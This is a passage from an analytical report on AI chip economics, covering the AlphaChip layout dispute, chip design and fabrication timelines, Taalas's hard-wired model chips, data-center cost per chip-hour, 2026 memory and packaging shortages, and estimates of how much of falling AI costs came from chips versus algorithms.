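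Researchers have argued most about AI in layout, because of Google's AlphaChip. AlphaChip works on floorplanning, the stage in which engineers decide where a chip's large blocks go. It learns by trial and error, placing the blocks one at a time, getting a score based on estimates such as wire length, and adjusting its choices to raise the score. Google's researchers described the method in *Nature* in 2021 and claimed it could produce a floor plan in under six hours, faster than human experts, according to AIwire's *Google’s Controversial AI Chip Paper Under Scrutiny Again* (2023).

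Google has continued to use the method, AlphaChip, which has produced layouts for three generations of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Google's researchers add in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that with each generation, AlphaChip laid out a larger share of the blocks and increased its lead over human experts.

Critics doubt that AlphaChip, Google's AI method for chip design, beats other software. Communications of the ACM reported that in March 2023 Andrew Kahng of UC San Diego, a leading researcher in chip-design software, presented tests in which the method did not perform as Google had claimed. Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, reached a similar conclusion in a review of the evidence. Synopsys competes with Google's method, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism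 of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

Google's researchers reply that Kahng's team did not run the method properly. The team left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip first trains on other chips. It also used a twentieth of the computing resources for collecting experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early. These differences are serious because a learning method's results depend on its training.

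*Nature* investigated the original paper, made corrections and published an addendum. According to the Wikipedia article *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the addendum disclosed that the study had used position data from commercial design software. The use of that data makes it harder to know how much of the result came from AlphaChip itself.

The dispute is unresolved. Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)* notes that no head-to-head comparison is available because the data behind the paper is proprietary. Another critic, Patrick Madden, argues in Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the question by running public benchmarks itself. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, but it does not show that AlphaChip is better than the best commercial tools.

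Google says AlphaChip saves thousands of hours of human work per TPU generation, according to Data Center Dynamics. Even if that is right, the effect on the whole schedule may be modest. If the saving is 5,000 hours and 20 engineers would have shared the work, it comes to about six weeks of calendar time, and less if other design work continues during those weeks.

### If design took a tenth of the time

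Suppose AI cut the time for all the design steps by 90 percent. The new total would be:

new total = 0.1 × design time + time for the remaining steps

The remaining steps take about 11 months, made up of five for the first masks, wafers and packages and six for everything after that.

| | At OpenAI's pace | At a typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 months | 18 months |
| Masks, first wafers, packaging and testing | 5 months | 5 months |
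| Debugging, volume production, racks and installation | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total today | 20 months | 29 months |
| Total with design cut by 90 percent | 12 months | 13 months |

Development would be 1.7 times as fast at OpenAI's pace and 2.3 times as fast at a typical pace. Cutting design time to zero would save only another month or two.

A 90 percent cut is also optimistic. Simulation and layout need computer time as well as human decisions, and many runs depend on the results of earlier ones. An AI workforce that generated far more tests and candidate layouts would need more processors to evaluate them, or software that needs fewer runs.

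At OpenAI's pace, the faster design saves about eight months, but if it led to one serious error that required a full second pass, the company would lose five of those months.

AI could also shorten some of the remaining 11 months. It could write much of the chip's software before the first chips arrived, then find faults in those chips faster. A company confident in its design could order production wafers at the same time as the prototypes and have chips in volume about five months after tape-out. With one month each for design and installation, the total would be about seven months. But if the prototypes revealed a serious error, the company might have to throw away the whole production run.

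All of these totals assume that an existing factory has room for the order.

Faster design would also let engineers wait longer before fixing the architecture, so the chip would suit newer models. A team that finishes its design in a month can base it on models that exist about a year before the chip is installed, while a team that needs 18 months has to predict what models will be like more than two years ahead.

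### Chips that engineers can change more quickly

The quickest way to get a new circuit is to load it into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a reprogrammable chip that contains many small logic units. A configuration file sets how the units connect. Engineers can generate a new file in hours or days and load it in seconds, without new masks or wafers.

Much of an FPGA's area goes to the switches that make it reprogrammable, so it has fewer arithmetic units than a custom chip of the same size, and its clock is slower. GPUs can already run new models through software, so an FPGA is mainly useful for operations that GPUs handle badly. Engineers also use FPGAs to test a new chip design before tape-out.

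Another approach keeps the transistors the same and changes only the metal wiring. In the early 2000s, companies sold "structured ASICs", chips with standard blocks that each customer could connect differently. They cost less to adapt than fully custom chips and ran faster than FPGAs. New wiring can make better use of what the chip already contains, but it cannot add arithmetic units or connections to HBM, so it cannot raise memory bandwidth beyond what the existing connections allow.

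### Chips built for a single model

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, uses the wiring method to build a finished model into a chip. The weights are part of the circuit, so the chip does not read them from HBM. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. The chips also need no advanced packaging.

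Taalas's first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports Taalas's claim that this is 73 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, at a tenth of the power. That implies the H200 generates about 230 tokens a second for one user. An H200 serving a large batch produces many times as many in total, so the difference in cost per token is much smaller than 73-fold.

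Taalas claims in Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. The Next Platform also describes the two months as the time from weights to working cards, but SiliconANGLE calls them the "tape-out time", which would leave out manufacturing.

A rough calculation supports Taalas's longer claim only if the factory keeps partly finished wafers in stock. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change between models, but processing 100 layers from a blank wafer at 1 to 1.5 days each would take 100 to 150 days, far more than two months. If a stocked wafer had 15 layers left, finishing them at 1.5 days each would take about three weeks, and packaging and testing would take up to six more. That makes about nine weeks, not counting the time to prepare the design or the two masks. Simpler packaging could offset some of that extra time.

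Taalas presented its HC1 chip 19 months after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but it also had to design the layers that all its chips share, so this timeline doesn't show whether two months is realistic. A better test would be how soon Taalas can deliver chips for a newly released model.

Each chip can run only the model built into it, which is the main drawback. Customers can make small adjustments with add-on weights, but running a new model requires new chips. HC1 also stores its weights in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes its answers worse than a GPU's. The second generation, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format.

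Large models need many chips. HC2 holds about 20 billion weights, so the 552 billion in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main network would need 28 chips, and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion would need 140. Each chip would hold a different part of the model and require its own pair of masks.

Long contexts are another problem, because the KV cache has to fit in on-chip memory. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 KB per token at two bytes per number. The median AgentX request, with 142,000 input tokens, would need 18.6 GB, about 80 times the on-chip memory of a Groq chip. With V4.1-Flash's compressed cache of 890 bytes per token, the same request would need about 126 MB, plus a few megabytes for recent tokens. Designing models with smaller caches could therefore make hard-wired chips much more practical for agents.

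AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on future conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to use Taalas's chips alongside its own GPUs, but LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) reports that how AMD will combine them is not yet clear.

A hard-wired chip could save the developer of an expensive AI researcher a lot of money within months instead of years. Bajic claims HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware, though that comparison is for a small model. But the developer would have to choose a model and order enough chips to run it widely, knowing that a better model might soon follow. If a successor arrived five months after the original, and the chips took two months to make, they would run the developer's best model for only three months. After that, they could still do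 simpler work, such as checking code or running routine experiments, as long as the older model was good enough.

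## Factory, packaging and memory supply, and the price of a chip-hour

A new chip design can lower costs only when a factory has room to make it, and in 2026 the factories that make AI chips and their memory were full. Buyers competed for the limited supply, which raised the price of a chip-second, one of the three factors in the cost of a task. Companies usually quote this price per hour. An hour on a recent Nvidia chip costs a large owner about $1.76, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, but the market rent in March 2026 was nearly three times as high.

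### What an hour costs the owner

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. The estimate is for a hypothetical American facility filled with GB200 racks, and the one gigawatt includes only the power available to computing equipment.

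To combine the purchase price with the running costs, Epoch AI converts each purchase into equal yearly payments that repay the price and give investors a return:

yearly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the number of years of use. The yearly payment is 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13 percent for buildings. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, the server figure implies five to six years of use, and about a quarter of each payment is the investors' return.

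The facility costs $8.5 billion a year, including operating costs. If a rack of 72 chips draws 131 kilowatts, a gigawatt can run about 550,000 chips, which provide 4.8 billion chip-hours a year.

| Part of the cost | Billions of dollars a year | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | 5.1 | 1.06 |
| Networking | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Building, cooling, substation and land | 1.8 | 0.37 |
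| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Total | 8.5 | 1.76 |

The building figure assumes $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware, an estimate from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The networking figure is the remainder, so both rows are approximate. The electricity figure assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and another 14 percent for cooling and other overheads.

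Free electricity would therefore lower the cost of a chip-hour by only 7 percent. How long the servers stay in use matters much more. Epoch AI calculates that the facility would cost about $13 billion a year, or $2.70 per chip-hour, if its computing equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion a year, or $1.45 per chip-hour, if it lasted seven.

These figures also assume that somebody uses every hour. An owner who rents out only 70 percent of the hours has to charge $2.51 for each to break even.

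### Physical costs and profits

Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63 percent of what the four largest American designers of AI chips spent on components at the end of 2025, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024. Packaging accounted for 15 percent, processor dies for 13 percent and smaller parts for about 10 percent. The prices are uncertain, so memory's true share at the end of 2025 could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent.

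Chips sell for far more than their components cost. The four designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, spent about $22 billion on components in 2024. That year Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s, according to Epoch AI's sales data. At the listed price of $25,000 each, they brought in $67 billion. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* says this price covers the chip alone, without the server. Even if all four companies' component spending had gone into these two Nvidia products, the components would have cost less than a third of the selling price.

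If the same ratio applies to GB200s, chip components account for at most 35 cents of the $1.06 that servers add to each chip-hour. The other 71 cents or more pays for the rest of the server, the cost of designing the chip and its software, and profit. Some of that profit comes from a better design and the rest from customers being unable to get enough chips elsewhere, but the data don't show how much comes from each.

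Component prices include profits too. Prices for some types of DRAM, the memory inside HBM stacks, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). The cost of processing a memory wafer can't have increased sevenfold in a year, so most of that rise was profit from scarcity. Ganglani reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) that SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make nearly all HBM, had record revenue of $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

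Older estimates can understate this. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* describes an undated analysis by the investment firm Bernstein that attributes only 3 to 4 percent of a data center's capital cost to chip factories and another 3 to 4 percent to memory makers.

### Rental prices in 2026

Computing hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, but in May 2026 the four-year-old H100 cost more to rent than it had several years before, according to CNAS. CNAS also cites an index in which B200 rents rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to $5.04 in mid-March.

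Prices were still rising in the autumn. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand rates on October 1, as TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports:

| Chip | Old rate per hour | New rate per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Most customers pay less than this. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even the lower figure is 37 percent above the $2 Erdil assumed in 2025.

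The GB200 and the B200 belong to the same generation, so the $5.04 index can be compared with the owner's cost of $1.76. The $3.28 difference includes expenses as well as profit, because a rental company may pay more for hardware and loans than a large cloud company does, and some of its chips sit idle between customers. But even at 70 percent occupancy, the rent was still twice the cost, which suggests that scarcity accounted for a large part of the difference.

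### What limits the number of chips

An AI chip needs processor dies from a leading-edge factory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join them. A shortage of any one limits production.

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC, which does most of this work, then expanded its capacity. Figures collected by Epoch AI show a nearly fivefold increase in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging remained tight in 2026, and the shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's chip production for the year from four million to three million.

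Processor dies were easier to get in 2025 than advanced packaging or HBM because AI companies could outbid other industries, such as phone makers, for wafers. The four designers used only about 12 percent of the world's leading-edge processor wafers that year, but over 90 percent of its advanced packaging and HBM.

That became harder as AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. CNAS reports that TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100 percent from late that year, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028 and reserved the entire output of an Arizona factory that TSMC had not yet begun to build.

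A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the finest patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, so a surge of new factories would also require ASML to expand.

Power was the most common constraint on AI data centers in 2024 and 2025, but by early 2026 several AI companies said chips had replaced it. The largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That includes getting power to the site, though developers probably choose places where they can get it quickly.

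| Input | State in 2026 | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 3-nanometer lines full | 2 to 4 years or longer for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | Tight but easing | Capacity nearly doubled during 2025 |
| HBM | Sold out | Several years for a new factory |
| Lithography machines | One supplier | Depends on ASML's own expansion |
| Power and buildings | No longer the main limit for many companies | Under 2 years at the largest sites |

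Despite these limits, the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. But Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow toward the same rate.

Some of this growth comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing capacity doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20 percent more powerful.

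### The memory shortage

The shortage began when memory makers, which were losing money in 2023 and 2024, cut spending on new factories before AI demand surged. They had good reason to be cautious, since repeated booms and gluts had reduced the industry from more than 20 large producers in the 1990s to three.

Demand for HBM then grew because AI companies bought more chips and each chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on the H200.

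A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so for each gigabyte of HBM a factory adds for AI chips, it gives up three or four gigabytes of DRAM for phones and computers. Memory makers could once offset this by fitting more data on each wafer, but CNAS notes that progress in memory density has stalled over the past decade.

Samsung and SK Hynix expect the memory shortage to last for years despite higher investment, Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*. Samsung said in July that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung*. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

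These companies benefit when customers fear a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity to binding multi-year contracts. The contracts don't prove that the companies believe their forecasts, since a manufacturer that feared a glut would also want long contracts.

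Some investors expect a glut, and a rally in memory stocks stalled in July over that concern (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Construction times make a glut before 2028 unlikely. If memory factories take as long to build as processor factories, those begun in 2026 will open between 2028 and 2030. The risk of a glut then depends on whether AI demand is still growing as fast as manufacturers assumed when they ordered the factories.

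### Whether demand for tokens will outgrow supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Its researchers estimated how many output tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. They used a bandwidth and arithmetic calculation like the one in the worked example, then adjusted it to match 111 benchmark runs. The GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40 percent of global AI computing capacity.

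They put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure assumes that software engineers around the world use AI as heavily as some engineers at Apple, who may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Token use at Google and across all providers has grown about tenfold a year, while capacity for a fixed model has grown 3.4-fold. Demand therefore gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year. If those rates continued, a shortage would begin after roughly these times:

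| Input tokens per request | Output capacity per second | If demand starts at 200 million | If demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4 years | 18 months |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

Context length matters as much as demand. Coding agents are near the bottom of the table, so they would face a shortage long before ordinary chatbots.

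The best reply is that the tenfold growth counts tokens from models of every size, at falling prices, so it doesn't measure demand for a trillion-weight model at a fixed price. Much of the growth may have come from small models becoming good enough for more tasks, and a token from a small model uses far less chip time. Epoch AI acknowledges this.

Newer data also suggest that chips have improved more at running agents than their arithmetic speed implies. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. At that rate, demand would outgrow capacity by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9, so developers would have to cut the chip time per token by more than half each year to keep up. New models and serving software have produced savings in that range before, but developers may not be able to repeat them.

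The same memory can run many more agents if they use smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones.

The rise in H100 rents is good evidence that a shortage already exists, because plentiful new chips would have made old ones cheaper. It is weaker evidence of how long the shortage will last. The reply is also weakest for the most capable model. If only one model can do human-level research, its developer can't switch to a smaller one until somebody trains a smaller model that can do it too.

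### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

Rising chip rents can outweigh the savings from better software. In the worked example, eight H100s at $2 an hour each produced a million output tokens for $0.63. If better software doubled the chips' output, the cost would fall to $0.31 at the same rent. At Nebius's new rate of $4.50 an hour, it would rise to $0.70, even though the work would take half as much chip time.

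Rising rents can cancel hardware progress in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years across chip generations. At that rate, a 19 percent rise in rent, such as Nebius's increase for the B200, offsets about seven and a half months of progress.

Efficiency can itself push rents up, because it makes each chip-hour more valuable:

most a provider will pay per chip-hour = tokens per chip-hour × price per token − other costs per chip-hour

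An H100 in the example produces 3.2 million tokens an hour. If tokens sell for $1 per million and there are no other costs, a provider would pay up to $3.20 to rent it for an hour. If only that provider's software became twice as fast, it could pay up to $6.40 and outbid its rivals. Once every provider has the same software, the extra tokens push down the token price, and the effect on rent depends on how many more tokens customers buy at the lower price.

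Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If token prices fall in line with chip time and the rent stays the same, making chips f times as productive changes the number of chips that customers need:

chips needed afterward ÷ chips needed before = f^(e − 1)

With f = 2 and e = 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as many tokens and need 41 percent more chips. With e = 0.5, they need 29 percent fewer chips. When e = 1.5, the supply of chips can't grow quickly enough, so the rent rises and offsets part of the saving.

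CNAS reports that demand has so far grown faster than efficiency, which is what an elasticity above 1 would produce. But models also became more capable over the same period, which would have raised demand even at constant prices, so this evidence can't show how much of the extra demand came from efficiency.

A company that owns its chips avoids rent increases, but they still affect its choices because they raise what it could earn by renting the chips out. A company running AI researchers on its own GB200s might spend $1.76 an hour on each chip, but it gives up the roughly $5 a customer would pay for that hour. If software halves the chip time each researcher needs, every chip-hour saved is worth about $5 to the company.

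Scarcity also affects when a company should retire its hardware. Meta has said it will keep some older data centers running for longer because it can't buy new servers fast enough. A longer life spreads the purchase price over more hours, so the owner's cost per hour can fall while market rents rise.

### What better engineering could add

Existing factories can make more working chips from the same wafers by raising their yield, the share of chips that work. Yield cannot exceed 100 percent, so a factory with an 80 percent yield can increase its output by at most a quarter.

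Yield is especially important for HBM, since one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98 percent chance of being good, 78 percent of stacks work. If the chance rises to 99 percent, 89 percent of stacks work, which gives 13 percent more memory without a new factory. Nvidia improved the yield of its Blackwell chips by changing a mask.

Better scheduling could reduce machines' idle time, but TSMC's 3-nanometer lines have little left to cut. Software that predicts breakdowns could help the company decide which maintenance it can safely delay. Gains of 10 or 20 percent are small compared with supply growth, which is already 2.5-fold a year.

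Faster construction could add much more. Factories take about twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan, according to a Semiconductor Digest article that CNAS cites, so physical limits alone don't determine construction time. AI could help with plans, permit applications and scheduling the arrival of crews and equipment. But the examples so far all come from human engineers and managers, so they show that improvement is possible, not how much AI would contribute.

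Some of the delay comes from fear of losing money. TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, but its chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. Customers can take on some of that risk. Some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines, which could persuade the company to start building sooner, though the factories would still take years to finish.

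## How much of the past cost decline came from chips and how much from software

New chip factories take years to build, so past cost declines are a good guide to the next year or two only if most of the decline came without new chips. Estimates of the yearly decline range from fivefold to 900-fold. One group that tried to separate the causes estimates that better models and software cut costs about threefold a year, though that figure probably includes some software gains that depended on new hardware.

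### How fast costs fell

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could match well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, fell by a factor of 40 a year.

The lowest and highest rates of decline are based on very little data. The lowest comes from six prices over 18 months, for models as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo at short programming exercises. The highest comes from four prices over seven months, for models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in that time, and extending the trend to a full year gives a roughly 900-fold drop. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

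In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, according to Roodman and Bye's summary.

Costs fell fastest for newly reached levels of performance, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years after a level was first reached, they fell by a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

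*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives the lowest of the three estimates.

| Measurement | What the researchers priced | Period | Yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | One token from a model that reaches a given score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, March 2026 | A full run of a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
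| Roodman, September 2026 | Reaching a given score on a benchmark | Since 2023 | 13 times |

Token prices can fall much faster than the cost of a task, because newer models often write more tokens. If each token costs a fortieth as much but the model writes five times as many, the task still costs an eighth as much. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token counts by its prices, so their figures include this effect. Their analysis also starts in April 2024, after the steep price cuts of 2023, and has nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's 2025 study.

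The two 2026 measurements may be consistent. For mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues' 90 percent confidence interval is 5 to 26 times a year, which includes Roodman's 16 to 19.

### How Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes

Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models, and took scores and token counts from Epoch AI. For each model they used the lowest price any provider offered. Their samples range from 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, to 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

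They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × date + error

The score term accounts for better models costing more, so c measures how the cost of a fixed score changes with time. If the date is in years and the logarithm is natural, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year, so a c of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold annual decline.

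The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It accounts for gains getting harder near the top of a test. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 percent is almost four times as large as a rise from 50 to 55 percent.

The main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, excluding any model that an earlier one beat on both benchmark score and cost. A buyer who cared only about that benchmark would have had no reason to choose the excluded models.

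To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation with open models only. Any company can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Finally, to remove the effect of better chips, they divided the result by 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7), assuming that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year.

| Benchmark and models | Data points | Yearly decline | 90 percent interval | Decline after removing chip gains |
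|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all | 53 | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.7 times |
| GPQA Diamond, open only | 35 | 4.6 times | 2.2 to 9.6 | 3.2 times |
| AIME mathematics, all | 42 | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 8.2 times |
| AIME mathematics, open only | 30 | 4.7 times | 1.9 to 11.3 | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 13 | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 3.3 times |

The two open-model rows give the headline estimate that algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues count better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as algorithmic progress, along with better serving software. SWE-bench Verified had too few open models to repeat the calculation, and its interval is so wide that costs may not have fallen at all.

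The causes multiply, so their shares have to come from logarithms:

share of a cause = ln(factor for that cause) ÷ ln(total decline)

Dividing the decline for all models by the decline for open models gives a rough factor for shrinking profit margins. On GPQA Diamond, margins account for a factor of 1.15, chips for 1.43 and algorithms for 3.2, so algorithms contributed 70 percent of the decline and chips 21 percent. On the AIME questions, the margin factor is 2.5, which lowers algorithms' share to 48 percent and chips' share to 15 percent.

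The split between chips and software also depends on how good the models are. The cost of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If chips improved 1.43-fold a year for both, they would account for about a tenth of the decline for the highest scores and two thirds for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may use distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more in their better models. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fast early on, which is probably another reason, since developers had reached the highest scores most recently.

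### How reliable the threefold estimate is

The exact rate of chip improvement makes little difference to the result. Gundlach and colleagues took their rate from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis by Robi Rahman. The title of that analysis gives a 30 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 would leave a 3.5-fold yearly improvement from algorithms on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the rise at 49 percent a year, which would leave a 3.1-fold improvement.

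The choice of models affects the estimate far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all 72 data points for open models on GPQA Diamond, not just those on the frontier, the yearly decline shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold. After they removed chip gains, the factor was 0.85, meaning that costs rose slightly. They argue that developers design many models for other goals, such as speed or skills the benchmark does not test. The frontier is therefore a better measure of what is possible, but the threefold rate describes the best models for a particular test, not a typical new release.

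In an earlier version posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gave a range of 3 to 10 times a year after removing the effects of competition and hardware, and noted significant uncertainty.

They also compare their result with a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that gain took two years, efficiency improved only about 1.8-fold a year.

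If subsidies grew over time, all of these figures would overstate how fast costs fell. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so prices may be below cost. A constant subsidy would not change the measured rate.

Prices from 2023 and 2024 offer a separate check, because chips barely improved in value during that time. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. Epoch AI's 2025 price data include two open models from Meta that were released a year apart in that period:

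- In July 2023, Llama 2 13B cost $0.56 per million tokens and scored 45 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam.
- In July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.10 and scored 71 percent.

The price fell 5.6-fold in a year while the score rose sharply. A host that replaced its A100 chips with H100s would have gotten only about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar. The newer model is smaller, and Meta's improved training explains why it could still score higher. Hosts' margins may also have shrunk, since the price of an unchanged model, Llama 2 7B, fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that costs can fall quickly without a new generation of chips.

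### What arithmetic per dollar leaves out

The threefold estimate measures chip progress by arithmetic per dollar. But when a model generates an answer, the chip usually spends most of its time reading memory, and large models also depend on the links between chips. The estimate therefore counts as algorithmic progress any inference gain from new chips that their arithmetic ratings do not capture.

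Epoch AI's 49 percent figure has a similar problem. It uses a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = operations per second × bits per number

A chip that can do 4 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or 8 quadrillion 4-bit ones, has the same rating in both modes, so adding circuits for 4-bit arithmetic can double the chip's useful output without raising its rating.

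Nvidia's GB300 is rated for 2.33 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. SemiWiki, a forum for the chip industry, summarizes tests of real inference in which Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as chips from the H100's generation, depending on how fast each user received tokens. If the GB300's rating is typical of those racks, the measured advantage was 4 to 28 times as large as arithmetic per dollar implies.

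NVIDIA claims that a GB300 rack can do agent work for as little as a tenth of the cost per token of an eight-chip H200 server. Each GB300 chip costs $2.31 an hour to own, compared with $1.22 for an H200, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*. To cut the cost per token to a tenth, a GB300 would therefore have to produce about 19 times as many tokens an hour as an H200.

Memory bandwidth does not explain the gap either. A GB300 reads about 8 terabytes a second, 2.4 times as much as an H100, but it costs twice as much per hour, so bandwidth per dollar rose by only about a fifth.

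*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index expresses each chip's performance in GB300 equivalents, according to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover the same growth in the number of chips, so dividing one by the other removes it:

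4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77

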